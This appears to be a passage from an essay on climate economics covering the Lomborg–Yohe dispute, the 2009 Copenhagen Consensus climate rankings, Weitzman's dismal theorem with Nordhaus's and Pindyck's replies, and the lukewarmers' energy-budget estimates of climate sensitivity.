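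Lomborg had a better case here than Yohe acknowledged. According to the paper, moderate warming could slightly raise total world income through the first half of the century. But the paper adds that this gain would be smaller and turn into a loss sooner if the calculation gave more weight to populous poor countries. A net gain in 2050 is also a weak argument for emitting more now, because today's carbon dioxide will still be warming the planet long after the gains end.

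Yohe had a stronger case on energy research. Lomborg had cited the paper to support research as an alternative to emission cuts, but its authors had never recommended that.

Ten days later, in *It's not about us*, Lomborg and Yohe (2008) withdrew their remarks about each other's motives and agreed that adaptation, emission cuts and research were all necessary in some combination. Their statement attributes the failure of emission cuts alone to "faulty design", but presents this as the opinion of the paper's authors rather than an admission by Lomborg. Lomborg and Yohe still disagreed about how much research could achieve without a carbon price.

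### The case for energy research

Lomborg's argument for clean energy research is probably the best part of his climate policy. If clean energy becomes cheaper than coal and oil, China and India will switch to it out of self-interest, without a treaty to negotiate or enforce. Companies tend to spend too little on such research because competitors can copy much of what they learn, so there is a good economic case for public funding. *A Better Way* (Lomborg 2008) proposed that every country spend 0.05% of its GDP on low-carbon energy research, which Lomborg put at about a tenth of the cost of Kyoto.

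Yohe's own paper supports this argument more than the quarrel suggests. Yohe and colleagues estimate that research and emission cuts together bring $50 billion more in benefits than the sum of the two done separately. Subtracting that and the $685 billion in benefits from emission cuts alone from the $1,717 billion total leaves roughly $980 billion in benefits from $50 billion of research, or nearly 20 to 1. They warn against valuing research by subtracting totals this way, because its value depends on the policy that goes with it. Still, Green's estimates are of the same order of magnitude, and so is the ratio of "possibly 11" that Lomborg and Yohe gave in their statement.

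All these ratios depend on the research working. Yohe and colleagues assumed that $50 billion would reduce emissions in 2100 from 67 to 48 billion tonnes without any carbon price, and took the cost from the Electric Power Research Institute. Even on that assumption, emissions keep rising and eventually exceed those under emission cuts alone.

Yohe objects that companies have less reason to adopt clean technology if pollution is free. This objection is strongest for capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and burying it, which always costs extra and has no market value without a carbon price. It is weaker for solar power, which can undercut coal if it gets cheap enough and has since become much cheaper.

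### 2009: research at the top, carbon taxes at the bottom

In September 2009, three months before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, Lomborg's centre held a ranking limited to climate policies. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate*, the centre asked five economists, including Schelling, which policies would bring the greatest net benefits if the world spent up to $250 billion a year for ten years.

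| Rating | Proposals, with rank |
|---|---|
| Very good | 1 research on marine cloud whitening; 2 energy research; 3 research on stratospheric aerosols; 4 research on carbon storage |
| Good | 5 planning for adaptation; 6 research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air |
| Fair | 7 technology transfers; 8 forests; 9 cleaner stoves in developing countries |
| Poor | 10 methane cuts; 11 cleaner diesel vehicles; 12 $20 carbon tax in rich countries |
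| Very poor | 13 $0.50 global carbon tax; 14 $3 global carbon tax; 15 $68 global carbon tax |

Marine cloud whitening means spraying seawater into clouds from ships so that they reflect more sunlight. Stratospheric aerosols would also reflect sunlight, but from much higher up. The panel recommended research on these methods, but not their use. It reasoned, sensibly, that cooling the planet directly would work quickly in an emergency, so the limits and risks were worth finding out early. Yohe and colleagues had also called for such research in 2008, while warning that the methods might alter rainfall and would not stop the oceans from acidifying.

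The proposals rated good or very good would cost about $110 billion a year, most of it for energy research. That left more than half of the budget unspent, so the panel can't have rejected carbon taxes for lack of money.

The choice of carbon taxes partly explains the results. Tol, who wrote the paper on emission cuts, supplied the three global taxes. In *Criticism of "Copenhagen Consensus on Climate" 2009*, Fog describes the steepest as starting at $250 per tonne of carbon ($68 per tonne of carbon dioxide) in 2010 and rising at the discount rate until 2100. At 5% a year, it would reach about $5,500 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The lowest tax, about $0.50, matched the social cost of carbon in Tol's FUND model.

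A simplified calculation shows why the steep tax does so badly. Companies make every cut that costs them less than the tax. If the cost rises evenly from zero as they cut more, the average tonne avoided costs half the tax, and so

benefit-cost ratio = 2 × damage per tonne ÷ tax per tonne

If each tonne emitted does $0.50 of damage, the benefit-cost ratio is 2 for the $0.50 tax, about 0.33 for the $3 tax and about 0.015 for the $68 tax. Fog reports that some of the schemes in Tol's paper had ratios of around 1 to 100 and that Tol considered them more or less silly.

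The result depends just as much on the damage estimate, and FUND's was strangely low. Tol's own survey of published estimates, in the same paper, had medians at least seven times higher. When Fog asked about the gap, Tol confirmed that the survey suggested a considerably higher value. Elsewhere Tol had favoured about $25 per tonne of carbon, or $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At that value, the $3 tax has a benefit-cost ratio above 4, but the $68 tax still fails the cost-benefit test. At the $200 that Nesje and colleagues calculated for 2020, even a tax starting at $68 would be well worth paying.

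The panel seems to have known that the options were poor. It said that a well-designed, gradual policy could reduce emissions substantially at low cost, and that anyone evaluating emission cuts should allow for unlikely but severe outcomes. The panel itself also added the $20 tax for rich countries, which it took from the 2008 paper.

The ranking left out the carbon tax in its second-placed proposal. Isabel Galiana and Green, who wrote the paper on energy research, wanted to fund the research with a charge of $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide that would double every decade, reaching $80 after forty years. The charge would start higher than two of the three carbon taxes that the panel called very poor. But a newspaper reader would have learned only that energy research beats carbon taxes. Two other contributors, Claudia Kemfert and Roger Pielke, objected afterwards that any policy to move the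 world economy off fossil fuels needs a carbon price.

The third general ranking, in 2012, was again based on a budget of $75 billion. Nutrition, malaria treatment and vaccination led the list of 16 recommended investments, and research on solar geoengineering (methods that reflect sunlight) came 12th. Galiana and Green resubmitted their proposal, but energy research did not make the list.

### Why the best carbon tax has a mediocre ratio

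A project that costs $1 billion and returns 20 to 1 has a net benefit of $19 billion, while one that costs $100 billion and returns 2 to 1 has a net benefit of $100 billion. A government with enough money should do both. If it can afford only one and neither can be divided, it should choose the larger one.

The critics' case for cheap health and nutrition measures is strong, because those are small projects competing for a fixed budget. If only $75 billion is available, spending it on vitamins and malaria treatment, with benefits around 20 times the cost, does far more good than spending it on a climate package with benefits 2.1 times the cost. This reasoning doesn't make climate policy a bad idea, and *The Top Ten Solutions to the World's Biggest Problems*, a report on the 2008 round in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, described other low-ranked proposals as "not bad". But the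 vitamins cost only $60 million a year, less than half a percent of the $18 billion that the climate package needed, so hardly anyone has to choose between the two.

A carbon tax has a further problem, because its ratio depends on how high governments set it. Imagine that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $60 of damage and that every extra dollar of tax cuts emissions by 0.1 billion tonnes a year:

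| Tax per tonne | Benefits | Costs | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $6 billion | $0.05 billion | 120 | $5.95 billion |
| $20 | $120 billion | $20 billion | 6 | $100 billion |
| $60 | $360 billion | $180 billion | 2 | $180 billion |
| $120 | $720 billion | $720 billion | 1 | $0 |

The $1 tax has a very high benefit-cost ratio because it prompts only the cheapest emissions cuts. Society does best with a tax of $60, where the last tonne avoided costs exactly what it saves, but the ratio is only 2. Cline's optimal tax had a ratio of 2.1 and Nordhaus's 2.4. These low ratios are roughly what a well-chosen carbon tax should produce, so it will always rank below smaller schemes in a list ordered by ratio.

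### Nordhaus and the fifty-year delay

Nordhaus's 2012 dispute with Cohen, Happer and Lindzen over delaying climate policy by fifty years centred on the same confusion between benefit-cost ratio and net benefit. It began when the three men and thirteen other scientists argued in The Wall Street Journal that there was no need to panic about warming. Nordhaus first replied in The New York Review of Books, where he put the cost of waiting at $2.3 trillion in 2005 prices, or $4.1 trillion after adjusting for later prices and growth.

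The three scientists defended using the ratio by fairly pointing out that Nordhaus's own book displays benefit-cost ratios in a summary table. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, they argued more persuasively that the choice of measure hardly mattered. They put the difference between the best policy and the delay at $0.94 trillion, about 4% of the total climate damage in the model, and said that the best policy would leave the world only about 0.1°C cooler. Nordhaus reran the calculation with a newer model and got the $3.5 trillion figure mentioned earlier.

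The economist David Friedman, who is sceptical of climate alarm, accepts in *Contra Nordhaus* that the difference between benefits and costs is what counts. But Friedman (2014) also argued that Nordhaus's $4.1 trillion was small. He calculated that it came to $48 billion a year over the rest of the century, or 0.06% of world income, which sounded to him more like a reason not to panic than a reason for drastic action.

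Friedman's calculation leaves out interest. The $4.1 trillion is a present value, so spreading it over equal yearly payments at 4% interest gives about $170 billion a year, or 0.2% of world income. He is right that such a small share doesn't justify panic, but it doesn't justify waiting either, because the $4.1 trillion is the loss from waiting after subtracting the cost of acting sooner. Nordhaus also thought his estimate was too low because the model could not properly include dangers such as the collapse of a large ice sheet.

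## 2009 to 2014: the dispute over unlikely but very large losses

Nordhaus admitted that his model left out dangers such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which is awkward for everyone who relies on the model. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that such outcomes could matter more than anything else in the calculation, including the discount rate. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he called the mathematical result behind this claim the "dismal theorem".

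### How a small chance can outweigh everything else

The idea behind the theorem needs only arithmetic. Suppose that people's well-being is −1 divided by their consumption. This is the same as setting η, the inequality aversion in Ramsey's rule, to 2, and η also measures how much people dislike risk. Without climate damage, consumption is 1. With it, people have a 98% chance of losing 2% and a 2% chance of losing 60%:

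expected well-being = −(0.98 ÷ 0.98 + 0.02 ÷ 0.40) = −1.05

A guaranteed consumption of 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.952, gives the same well-being. So people should be willing to give up about 4.8% of their income to avoid the whole gamble, including the ordinary damage. An analyst who looked only at the most likely outcome would estimate only 2%.

The next table makes the bad case worse but keeps its probability at 2%.

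| Loss in the bad case | Expected loss | Worth paying to avoid the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 66.7% |
| 99.9% | 4.0% | 95.2% |

The expected loss hardly changes, but the payment rises enormously, because each halving of what people have left doubles the harm.

A larger loss can add just as much to the sum even if it is less likely. A 2% chance of losing 99% adds 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, and a 0.2% chance of losing 99.9% also adds 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2. If the probability keeps falling only in proportion to what people have left, each further tenfold drop adds another 2, and the total has no limit.

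### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, future consumption after climate damage is C, and y is the logarithm of C. One more unit of future consumption is worth β × C^(−η) units today, where β is the discount for pure time preference. Its expected value is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The integral is finite only if f(y) shrinks fast enough to compensate.

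If y follows a bell curve of known width, E[M] is finite. Weitzman supposed instead that nobody knows the width, s, which represents climate sensitivity. People have to estimate s from n past observations, starting from a prior belief proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a distribution whose tail shrinks only as a power of y, with exponent n + k. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so E[M] is infinite for any finite amount of data.

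To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption. He tied it to a number, λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Here λ is the equivalent for the end of civilisation, in multiples of yearly consumption per person. The theorem then becomes:

E[M] → ∞ as λ → ∞, for any n and k

This result requires that people can't rule out very large values of s in advance, that they remain averse to risk however poor they become, and that their losses have no known limit. Weitzman also assumed that the logarithm of consumption falls in proportion to warming, which implies far larger losses at high temperatures than the formula in DICE.

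If those assumptions hold, an analysis of the most likely outcome isn't even a rough approximation to the full answer. With thin tails, an economist can ignore everything beyond some point and lose little. With fat tails, the answer depends on where the economist stops. Weitzman gives an example in which λ is 1,000 and civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ending. If η is 2, the formula for the share of consumption worth paying to prevent this works out as

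share = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)

where p is the probability, so the answer is 83%. With λ at 100, roughly the figure for one person's life, it is 33%. With λ at 10,000 it is 98%. Nobody knows which value is right, and I think this sensitivity is a better argument than the infinity.

### Temperatures and damage in the tail

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compared two distributions of climate sensitivity that match for ordinary outcomes. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

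| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 1 in 3 billion |

Economists can't use data on likely outcomes to choose between the two columns, even though 10°C of warming is a serious possibility in one and a negligible one in the other.

A fat tail in temperature still doesn't matter much if the damage formula gives small losses even for extreme warming. In the 2008 edition of DICE, 10°C of warming costs 19% of output. If the economy grows 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. Weitzman contrasted this with a study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, who estimated that with 11 to 12°C of warming, heat and humidity could sometimes kill a person within about six hours in the places where more than half of people live today.

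He acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. Nordhaus later told The Week that a quadratic curve fits the available estimates better than the alternatives. That's a reasonable defence at 2 or 3°C, but hardly any estimates exist for much higher temperatures. Even the harsher formula in the 2023 edition gives a loss of only about 35% at 10°C.

### Nordhaus's objections

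In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010).

Nordhaus's most memorable example is an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies would tolerate a risk that small, so Nordhaus concluded that the function must be wrong near zero consumption. I agree with him about the function. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that economists can easily remove the infinity, but the large finite number that replaces it depends on obscure choices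 about how they remove it. He added that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own models.

Nordhaus also attacked the temperature estimates in Weitzman's 2009 article. Weitzman had taken from each of 22 studies the climate sensitivity that had a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these values averaged 7°C. He then allowed for carbon that warming might release from thawing soils. A standard formula puts sensitivity at 1.2 ÷ (1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. A sensitivity of 7°C means g is about 0.828, and adding 0.067 for the soils raises sensitivity to 11.5°C. Weitzman rounded this to a 5% chance of more than 10°C, and similar steps gave him a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

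Nordhaus pointed out that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the risk if the studies provide independent evidence, because combining them should narrow the range. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists treat the studies as rival models, not repeated measurements, and that even a 2% chance would be disturbing. Still, the 20°C figure deserves very little weight, because it relies on a tiny change in g near the point where the formula's result approaches infinity.

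Nordhaus also suggested cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show temperature and carbon dioxide rising together, and the correlation implies a sensitivity of about 11°C. That figure should be an overestimate, because warming also releases carbon dioxide. The cutoff removes the infinity if damage at 12°C is itself limited. But it leaves open how bad life would be at that temperature, which was Weitzman's main worry.

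Nordhaus used economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 as evidence on losses. He calculated that the tail of their distribution would be fat enough for the theorem only if risk aversion were at least 4, well above the usual values. He appears to have made a mistake, because he estimated the exponent from the cumulative probability of a collapse but put it into a condition that needs the exponent of the density, which is one lower. Correcting this reduces the threshold to about 3, or 2.3 with his lowest estimates. His conclusion still holds at the usual value of 2, but by a smaller margin. These countries could also trade with a functioning world economy and get help from it, which wouldn't be possible in a global collapse.

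### Can policy remove the tail, and can it wait?

Nordhaus noticed that the theorem does not include the effect of any policy. Even an enormous risk does not justify any spending if nothing people do will reduce it. In the earlier example with a 99% loss, avoiding the whole gamble is worth 67% of income. A policy that halves the chance of the disaster is worth about 33%, and one that prevents the ordinary 2% loss but leaves the disaster just as likely is worth 0.7%.

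So the case for cutting emissions depends on how much the cuts reduce the chance of extreme warming. In Weitzman's fat-tailed calculations, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 reduces the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.8%.

A critique published by the Independent Institute makes the related complaint that Weitzman assumed there would be no policy to control emissions. It also wrongly says that he treated all scenarios as equally likely. He gave the 22 studies equal weight, but the outcomes within them had very different probabilities.

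Nordhaus's other main reply was that people can learn how bad the problem is and change course. Weitzman called reliance on this "an article of faith". He cited estimates that if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. Before industrialisation it was 280. By the time people knew they were heading for disaster, most of the gas responsible would already be in the air, and no one had a workable way to remove it on a large scale.

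However, the climate's slow response also supports Nordhaus's position. The climate scientist Gerard Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman pointed out that the oceans warm so slowly that the temperatures in the fat tail wouldn't arrive for many centuries. They concluded that the tail would have little effect on an economic analysis that used a substantial discount rate and assumed large damage only at very high temperatures.

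Weitzman was too quick to suggest that the debate about discounting may be secondary, because the discount rate greatly changes the result of one of his own calculations. Americans value a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If a 5% chance of 10°C of warming amounts to a 5% chance of the end of humanity, each person should pay ten years' income to avoid it. Weitzman admitted that this estimate had serious flaws and left out discounting. If the disaster is 200 years away, a 2% discount rate reduces the payment to about ten weeks' income and a 5% rate to about five hours' income. People will probably be richer by then and value their lives more highly, which would raise both figures, but the choice of discount rate would still matter.

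### Pindyck on thin tails

Robert Pindyck of MIT thought that economists were paying too much attention to the shape of the tail. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he argued that an extra dollar can't be infinitely valuable, even to someone who has almost nothing. If its value has a limit, a fat tail no longer justifies giving up nearly all income. Depending on that limit, the degree of risk aversion and the damage formula, a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one.

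Weitzman's own figures show that a thin-tailed distribution can be more worrying than a fat-tailed one if most of the harm is done by the time warming reaches 5°C. At 800 parts per million, the thin-tailed distribution gives a 42% chance of at least 5°C, against 38% for the fat-tailed one. The fat-tailed distribution puts more probability on the extremes, which leaves less for outcomes that are very bad but not extreme.

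In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published estimates of warming and its economic effects. He modelled warming as permanently slowing economic growth, a harsher assumption than a one-time loss of output. Even so, he found that society would generally be willing to give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming, except under extreme assumptions. He thought this result was consistent with moderate emission cuts.

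### Other disasters competing for the same money

Jim Manzi, an American software entrepreneur who wrote about climate policy for conservative magazines, objected that Weitzman's reasoning would justify unlimited spending on any disaster people can imagine. Taken literally, the theorem does imply this. It also gives an unfair advantage to whoever imagines the worst outcome, because a tiny probability of a large enough loss will outweigh any amount of ordinary evidence.

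Weitzman considered cost-benefit analysis "valuable, even indispensable", and he did not recommend unlimited spending. *Reason* magazine wrongly reported, in *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, that he thought the method should not apply to climate catastrophes. Weitzman wanted economists to test many assumptions about extremes and be open about how much their answers changed. He compared climate policy to fire insurance. If one adviser calls a policy unnecessary and an equally credible one calls it essential, he argued, a homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because being wrong without insurance costs far more than buying a policy that wasn't needed.

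His list of rival catastrophes included pandemics, nuclear proliferation, biotechnology, asteroids and runaway computer systems. He argued that these other risks were no reason to ignore climate change, and that each might deserve its own rough calculation. He also thought climate change was the most worrying, because people know less about its limits. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the chance of one hitting within two centuries is thousands of times smaller than the 1% he gave to 20°C of warming. On genetically modified crops, he argued that evolution has already tried countless mutations without producing an organism that takes over.

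Weitzman's asteroid comparison holds even if his 1% estimate is much too high. But he made no similar comparison with pandemics or nuclear war, which have a much stronger claim to the money than asteroids or modified crops.

*Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Pindyck, showed that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be. Each project makes people poorer, so paying for the next one is a greater sacrifice.

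Here is an example using their method, with η at 2. Society faces ten independent threats. It would give up 10% of its consumption permanently to remove any one of them, and removing one costs 8%. Every project therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If society removes m of the threats, the expected harm from low consumption changes by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.92)^m ÷ (1 + m ÷ 9)

so anything below 1 is an improvement. Removing one threat gives 0.978, and removing three gives 0.963, the best result available. Removing all ten gives 1.09, which is worse than doing nothing.

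This supports the critics' claim that people shouldn't judge climate policy in isolation. But the effect is large only when the projects take up a large share of income. If each costs a tenth of a percent of income, the interaction among ten of them is very small. The result also doesn't show that climate policy is the project to drop, because that depends on each project's costs and benefits.

### How Lomborg and Tol treated extremes

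Tol recognised the problem before Weitzman did. In *Is the Uncertainty about Climate Change Too Large for Expected Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (2003), he ran his FUND model with uncertain inputs and found a small chance that warming would put some regional economies into long-term decline. Because Ramsey's rule gives extra weight to losses when people are getting poorer, the spread of the results became unlimited. Weitzman credited Tol with using model runs to show why unlikely but very large losses matter.

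The 2008 Copenhagen Consensus paper that Tol wrote with Yohe and others limited the extremes by considering climate sensitivities only up to 7.5°C. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) estimated how fat the tail is in calculations of the social cost of carbon. Two of the three models tested did not support the theorem. The third did when risk aversion was low, which also lowers the discount rate in such models. Whatever one thinks of his central estimates, Tol took the extremes seriously and tested them.

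Lomborg mostly left out unlikely but very large losses. In the book *Cool It*, he disputed individual disaster stories, such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream that freezes Europe, but this does little to establish the combined chance that something goes badly wrong. His later figures are central estimates from Nordhaus's models, which count catastrophe only as part of an average loss and so don't show how much people would pay to avoid the worst cases. His 2004 panel gave its lowest ranking to the one tax designed for very high climate sensitivity. The nearest he came to a policy for extremes was the 2009 project's support for research into cooling the planet directly, which Weitzman also wanted as a backup.

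Lomborg's estimate that climate damage will cost 3.6% of income by the end of the century would be much higher if it included a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose there were a 99% chance of losing 3.6% and a 1% chance of losing 90%. If well-being again equals −1 divided by consumption, avoiding this gamble would be worth about 11% of income, three times Lomborg's figure. He could fairly answer that growth provides some protection, since on his forecast people who lost 90% would still have 45% of today's average income. But that assumes growth would continue until the catastrophe.

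### What economists have concluded since

Few economists now defend the dismal theorem as a literal guide to spending. Even when E[M] is infinite, it measures only the value of the first guaranteed unit of future consumption. Once people have secured that unit, their consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the next unit is worth only a finite amount.

Weitzman's criticism of the models has lasted better. In 2012 he published a damage formula with losses of 50% of output at 6°C of warming and 99% at 12°C, compared with 8% and 26% in the version of DICE he had criticised. Other economists have used his formula to test their results. Pindyck went further in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), calling integrated assessment models close to useless for policy because their damage formulas have no real basis and the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe. He still favoured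 a carbon tax, partly as insurance. Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor, quoted in The Intercept, similarly found models like Nordhaus's "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk".

Climate scientists have since narrowed the range of climate sensitivity, which makes Weitzman's highest temperatures look less likely. But estimates of the damage have risen. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Frances Moore and colleagues combined 1,823 published estimates of the social cost of carbon with a survey of experts. The published values had a heavy upper tail. After adjusting for the experts' views on what the studies had left out, Moore's team calculated an average of $283 a tonne for 2020, with half of the distribution between $97 and $369.

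Losses once treated as unlikely extremes have also begun to appear as central estimates. In *Reconsidering the Macroeconomic Damages of Severe Warming* (2025), Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman took three influential statistical models that relate a country's growth to its own weather and added weather in the rest of the world, since droughts and floods abroad also disrupt trade. For a scenario with very high emissions, this raised the average projected loss of world output by 2100 from 11% to 40%. The estimate is far from settled, because one added variable changed it so much, and that variable could be picking up other shocks that hit many countries in the same year.

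## The lukewarmers: low climate sensitivity and the claimed benefits of mild warming

Weitzman's case depended on the chance that climate sensitivity is very high, but the lukewarmers argued that it is probably low. If doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 2°C rather than 3°C, much of the projected damage disappears, and rapid emission cuts become harder to justify.

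In the 2023 edition of DICE, warming reduces world output by 0.8% at 1.5°C, 1.4% at 2°C, 3.1% at 3°C and 7% at 4.5°C. A low best estimate of climate sensitivity is therefore reassuring only if high sensitivity is also unlikely.

### Who the lukewarmers are

The word "lukewarmer" came from climate blogs. Paul Matthews, in a comment on Making Science Public's history of the word, traced the idea to John Daly, an early sceptic in Tasmania whose website was offering "a lukewarm view of global warming" by 2001. People occasionally used "lukewarmer" on the blog Climate Audit from about 2006. It caught on in 2008, when the blogger Lucia Liljegren called herself one, meaning that she thought greenhouse gases had warmed the world but doubted that the impact would be extreme.

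Newspapers took up the word slowly. Brigitte Nerlich, who wrote its history, searched English-language news up to May 2015 and found only 35 separate articles that used it, the earliest from January 2010. Ridley had written seven of them and David Rose, of the Mail on Sunday, another four. The Australian even credited Ridley with inventing the word.

Steven Mosher, one of the early lukewarmers, gave the most precise definition. If lukewarmers had to bet on whether climate sensitivity is above or below 3°C, he said, they would choose below. He added a lower limit of about 1.2°C in the comments under Judith Curry's post *Lukewarming*.

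That limit comes from basic physics. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre. A planet gives off more heat as it warms, and at the Earth's effective temperature of 255 kelvin the increase is about 3.8 watts per square metre for each degree. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly 1°C of warming. Climate models, which allow for differences between latitudes and seasons, give 1.2°C.

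Any warming beyond 1.2°C comes from feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. In the formula Weitzman used, 1.2 ÷ (1 − g), g is the strength of the feedbacks, and a sensitivity of 3°C requires a g of 0.6, while 2°C requires 0.4. So lukewarmers, on Mosher's definition, accept that feedbacks amplify the warming and disagree with most climate scientists only about how much.

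Beyond that they differ a good deal:

- Ridley guessed in 2015 that the world would warm by about 1°C this century. He had believed in dangerous warming as science editor of The Economist in the 1980s, but lost confidence when temperatures rose more slowly than predicted and he learned that feedbacks accounted for about two thirds of the forecast.
- Patrick Michaels, a climatologist, and Paul Knappenberger wrote one of the two books Curry discussed. They argued that climate models had predicted far too much warming for nearly thirty years, and that federal funding of science encouraged alarm.
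- Nic Lewis, a retired financier, published estimates of climate sensitivity in scientific journals. He did more than anyone else to give the position a technical basis.
- Curry, a climate scientist and later one of the authors of the US Energy Department's 2025 climate report, accepted the label only in part. She thought the evidence pointed towards mild warming but was too uncertain to rule out high sensitivity or catastrophe.

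Rose also called Lomborg a lukewarmer. The label fits him badly because he takes his warming estimates from mainstream models and argues mainly about costs.

Curry's version is the most defensible. Ridley called the feedbacks "highly uncertain" and treated that as a reason to expect little warming, but if nobody knows how strong they are, they could also be stronger than the models assume. The blog ...and Then There's Physics criticized lukewarmers for reasoning that everything could be fine and then acting as though it will be. That is a fair criticism of Ridley, but not of Curry, or of Thomas Fuller, who wrote the other book. Fuller thought the sensible first steps, such as his carbon tax, were the same whether the world faced 2°C of warming or 4°C.

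### The energy-budget method

Lewis's estimates relied on a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that escapes to space, and scientists call the resulting push on the climate a forcing, measured in watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it gives off more heat, which cancels part of the forcing. The rest continues to flow into the planet, nearly all of it into the oceans. The forcing minus this heat uptake is therefore the part that warming has cancelled so far. Assuming that each further degree cancels the same amount,

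climate sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ × observed warming ÷ (change in forcing − change in heat uptake)

Otto, Otto and colleagues (2013), in *Energy budget constraints on climate response*, compared the decade from 2000 to 2009 with the period from 1860 to 1879. The world had warmed by 0.75°C, the forcing had risen by 1.95 watts and the heat uptake by 0.65 watts. They took the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide to be 3.44 watts, so

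climate sensitivity = 3.44 × 0.75 ÷ (1.95 − 0.65) ≈ 2.0°C

The 0.75°C of warming had cancelled 1.3 watts, or about 1.7 watts per degree. At that rate, it takes 2°C of warming to cancel 3.44 watts.

Lewis's 16 co-authors on this paper included prominent climate scientists such as Myles Allen, Piers Forster and Gunnar Myhre, which made it hard to dismiss as fringe work. Lewis and Curry then applied the same method to figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, in *The implications for climate sensitivity of AR5 forcing and heat uptake estimates* (2014).

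But the range around the 2.0°C was wide, and it moved with the inputs. These are some of the alternatives that Otto and colleagues tested:

| Inputs | Climate sensitivity | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.0°C | 1.2–3.9°C |
| Different data on ocean heat | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.3°C |
| 3.7 watts for doubled carbon dioxide | 2.2°C | 1.4–4.0°C |
| No adjustment for aerosols | 2.4°C | 1.4–5.7°C |

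Aerosols are tiny airborne particles, many of them from burning coal and oil, that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. This cooling offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. If it offsets a lot, the net forcing has been small, and the climate must be quite sensitive to have warmed by 0.75°C. Otto and colleagues added 0.3 watts to their forcing for 2010 because of satellite evidence that the cooling was weaker than models suggested. Without that adjustment, the top of their sensitivity range rises from 3.9°C to 5.7°C.

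### Why the method may read low

The calculation assumes that each degree of warming will always cancel the same amount of forcing. In climate models, the amount depends on where the warming happens, which scientists call the pattern effect. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed quickly, while parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little or cooled. Cool water in those areas helps to maintain low clouds, which reflect sunlight. If those areas catch up, the clouds will thin and each further degree will cancel less of the forcing.

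The delay in the Southern Ocean also hides slow feedbacks, since most of the warming there is still to come and the sea ice and clouds have yet to respond to it. Many scientists therefore treat an energy-budget estimate as a lower bound on the eventual warming.

Armour (2017) used 21 climate models to estimate how much feedbacks change over time, then corrected the energy-budget estimate of sensitivity for that change. If eventual sensitivity is a quarter higher than the sensitivity inferred from warming so far, Otto's estimate of 2.0°C becomes 2.5°C.

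Lukewarmers can reasonably object that this correction comes from the models they distrust. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that the latest models fail to reproduce some observed trends in sea-surface temperature. Satellite measurements of the planet's energy balance go back only to 2001, so they can't yet establish how feedbacks have changed. Still, making no correction means assuming that an unusual pattern of warming will last for centuries, which there is little reason to expect.

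### How the estimates changed after 2013

In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range from 2°C to 1.5°C, left the top at 4.5°C and declined to give a best estimate. This restored the range that scientists had generally used from 1979 until 2007, but Ridley called it the panel's "conversion to lukewarming". He had some reason to feel vindicated, because he had argued in The Wall Street Journal in 2012 that new data supported lower estimates.

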